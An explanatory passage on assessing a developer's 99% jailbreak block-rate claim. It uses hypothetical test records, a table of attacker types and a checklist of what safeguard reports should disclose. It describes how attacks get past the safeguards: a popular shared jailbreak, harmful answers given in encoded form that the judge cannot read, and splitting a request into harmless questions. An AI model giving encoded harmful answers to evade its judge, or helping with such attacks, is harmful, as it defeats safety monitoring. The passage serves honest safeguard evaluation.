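In the test records, the best jailbreak produced 80 of the 100 harmful answers. The others produced the remaining 20, including answers to ten questions on which the best one failed, so 90 questions got a harmful answer from at least one jailbreak. The system also gave 300 encoded answers, which the judge couldn't read. Decoding them reveals another 150 harmful answers, including answers to six of the ten remaining questions.

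| Attacker | What they do | Result | What remains of the 99% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic novice | Tries a random published jailbreak on one question, then gives up | Fails 99% of the time | All of it |
| Persistent novice | Uses the best jailbreak, which somebody shared on a forum | Gets answers to 80 of the 100 questions | Nothing, unless the developer blocks that jailbreak in time |
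| Expert | Tries every jailbreak on one question and decodes the answers | Gets an answer to 96 of the 100 possible questions | Four questions withstood every jailbreak |
| Group | Asks 200 harmless questions and combines the answers | Has an 82% chance that the system blocks none of them | Nothing, because the test included no such attempts |

Ignoring even the opportunistic novice is safe only if real novices choose jailbreaks at random. If most of them find the best jailbreak because it is the most popular, they are in the same position as the persistent novice.

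The group's 82% comes from the false-positive rate, since 0.999<sup>200</sup> is about 0.82. It doesn't show that the group can cause harm.

The developer's announcement doesn't contain enough information to work out most of this table. A report on a block rate should therefore state:

- **Which attempts it counts.** If many of the 100 jailbreaks don't work even on an unguarded model, the system had less to block than the 99% suggests.
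- **What "blocked" means and who judged the answers.** In this example, 150 harmful answers in code counted as blocked.
- **How the successes are distributed.** The same 99% could come from one jailbreak that answers all 100 questions or from 100 jailbreaks that answer one each. The persistent novice would get everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second.
- **What the attackers knew, saw and could spend.** All the jailbreaks here were already public, so the result says little about an attacker who designs a new one for this system.
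- **The false-positive rate and the traffic used to measure it.** This affects ordinary users, and it is also the figure that matters for the group.
- **What attackers could do without the system.** The report should name the alternative tools and give the date of the comparison, because better open models may appear within months.
- **Which users and products the figure covers.** Exempt customers, contractors and people whose requests go to a fallback model may face different safeguards.
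- **What happens after a successful attack.** A jailbreak that works for a day is less useful to the persistent novice than one that works for a year, but the expert may need only a few minutes.
- **Who chose the assumptions and who has checked them.** If the developer has to keep the threat model secret, it can still name the outsiders who read it and say whether they also saw the test records.
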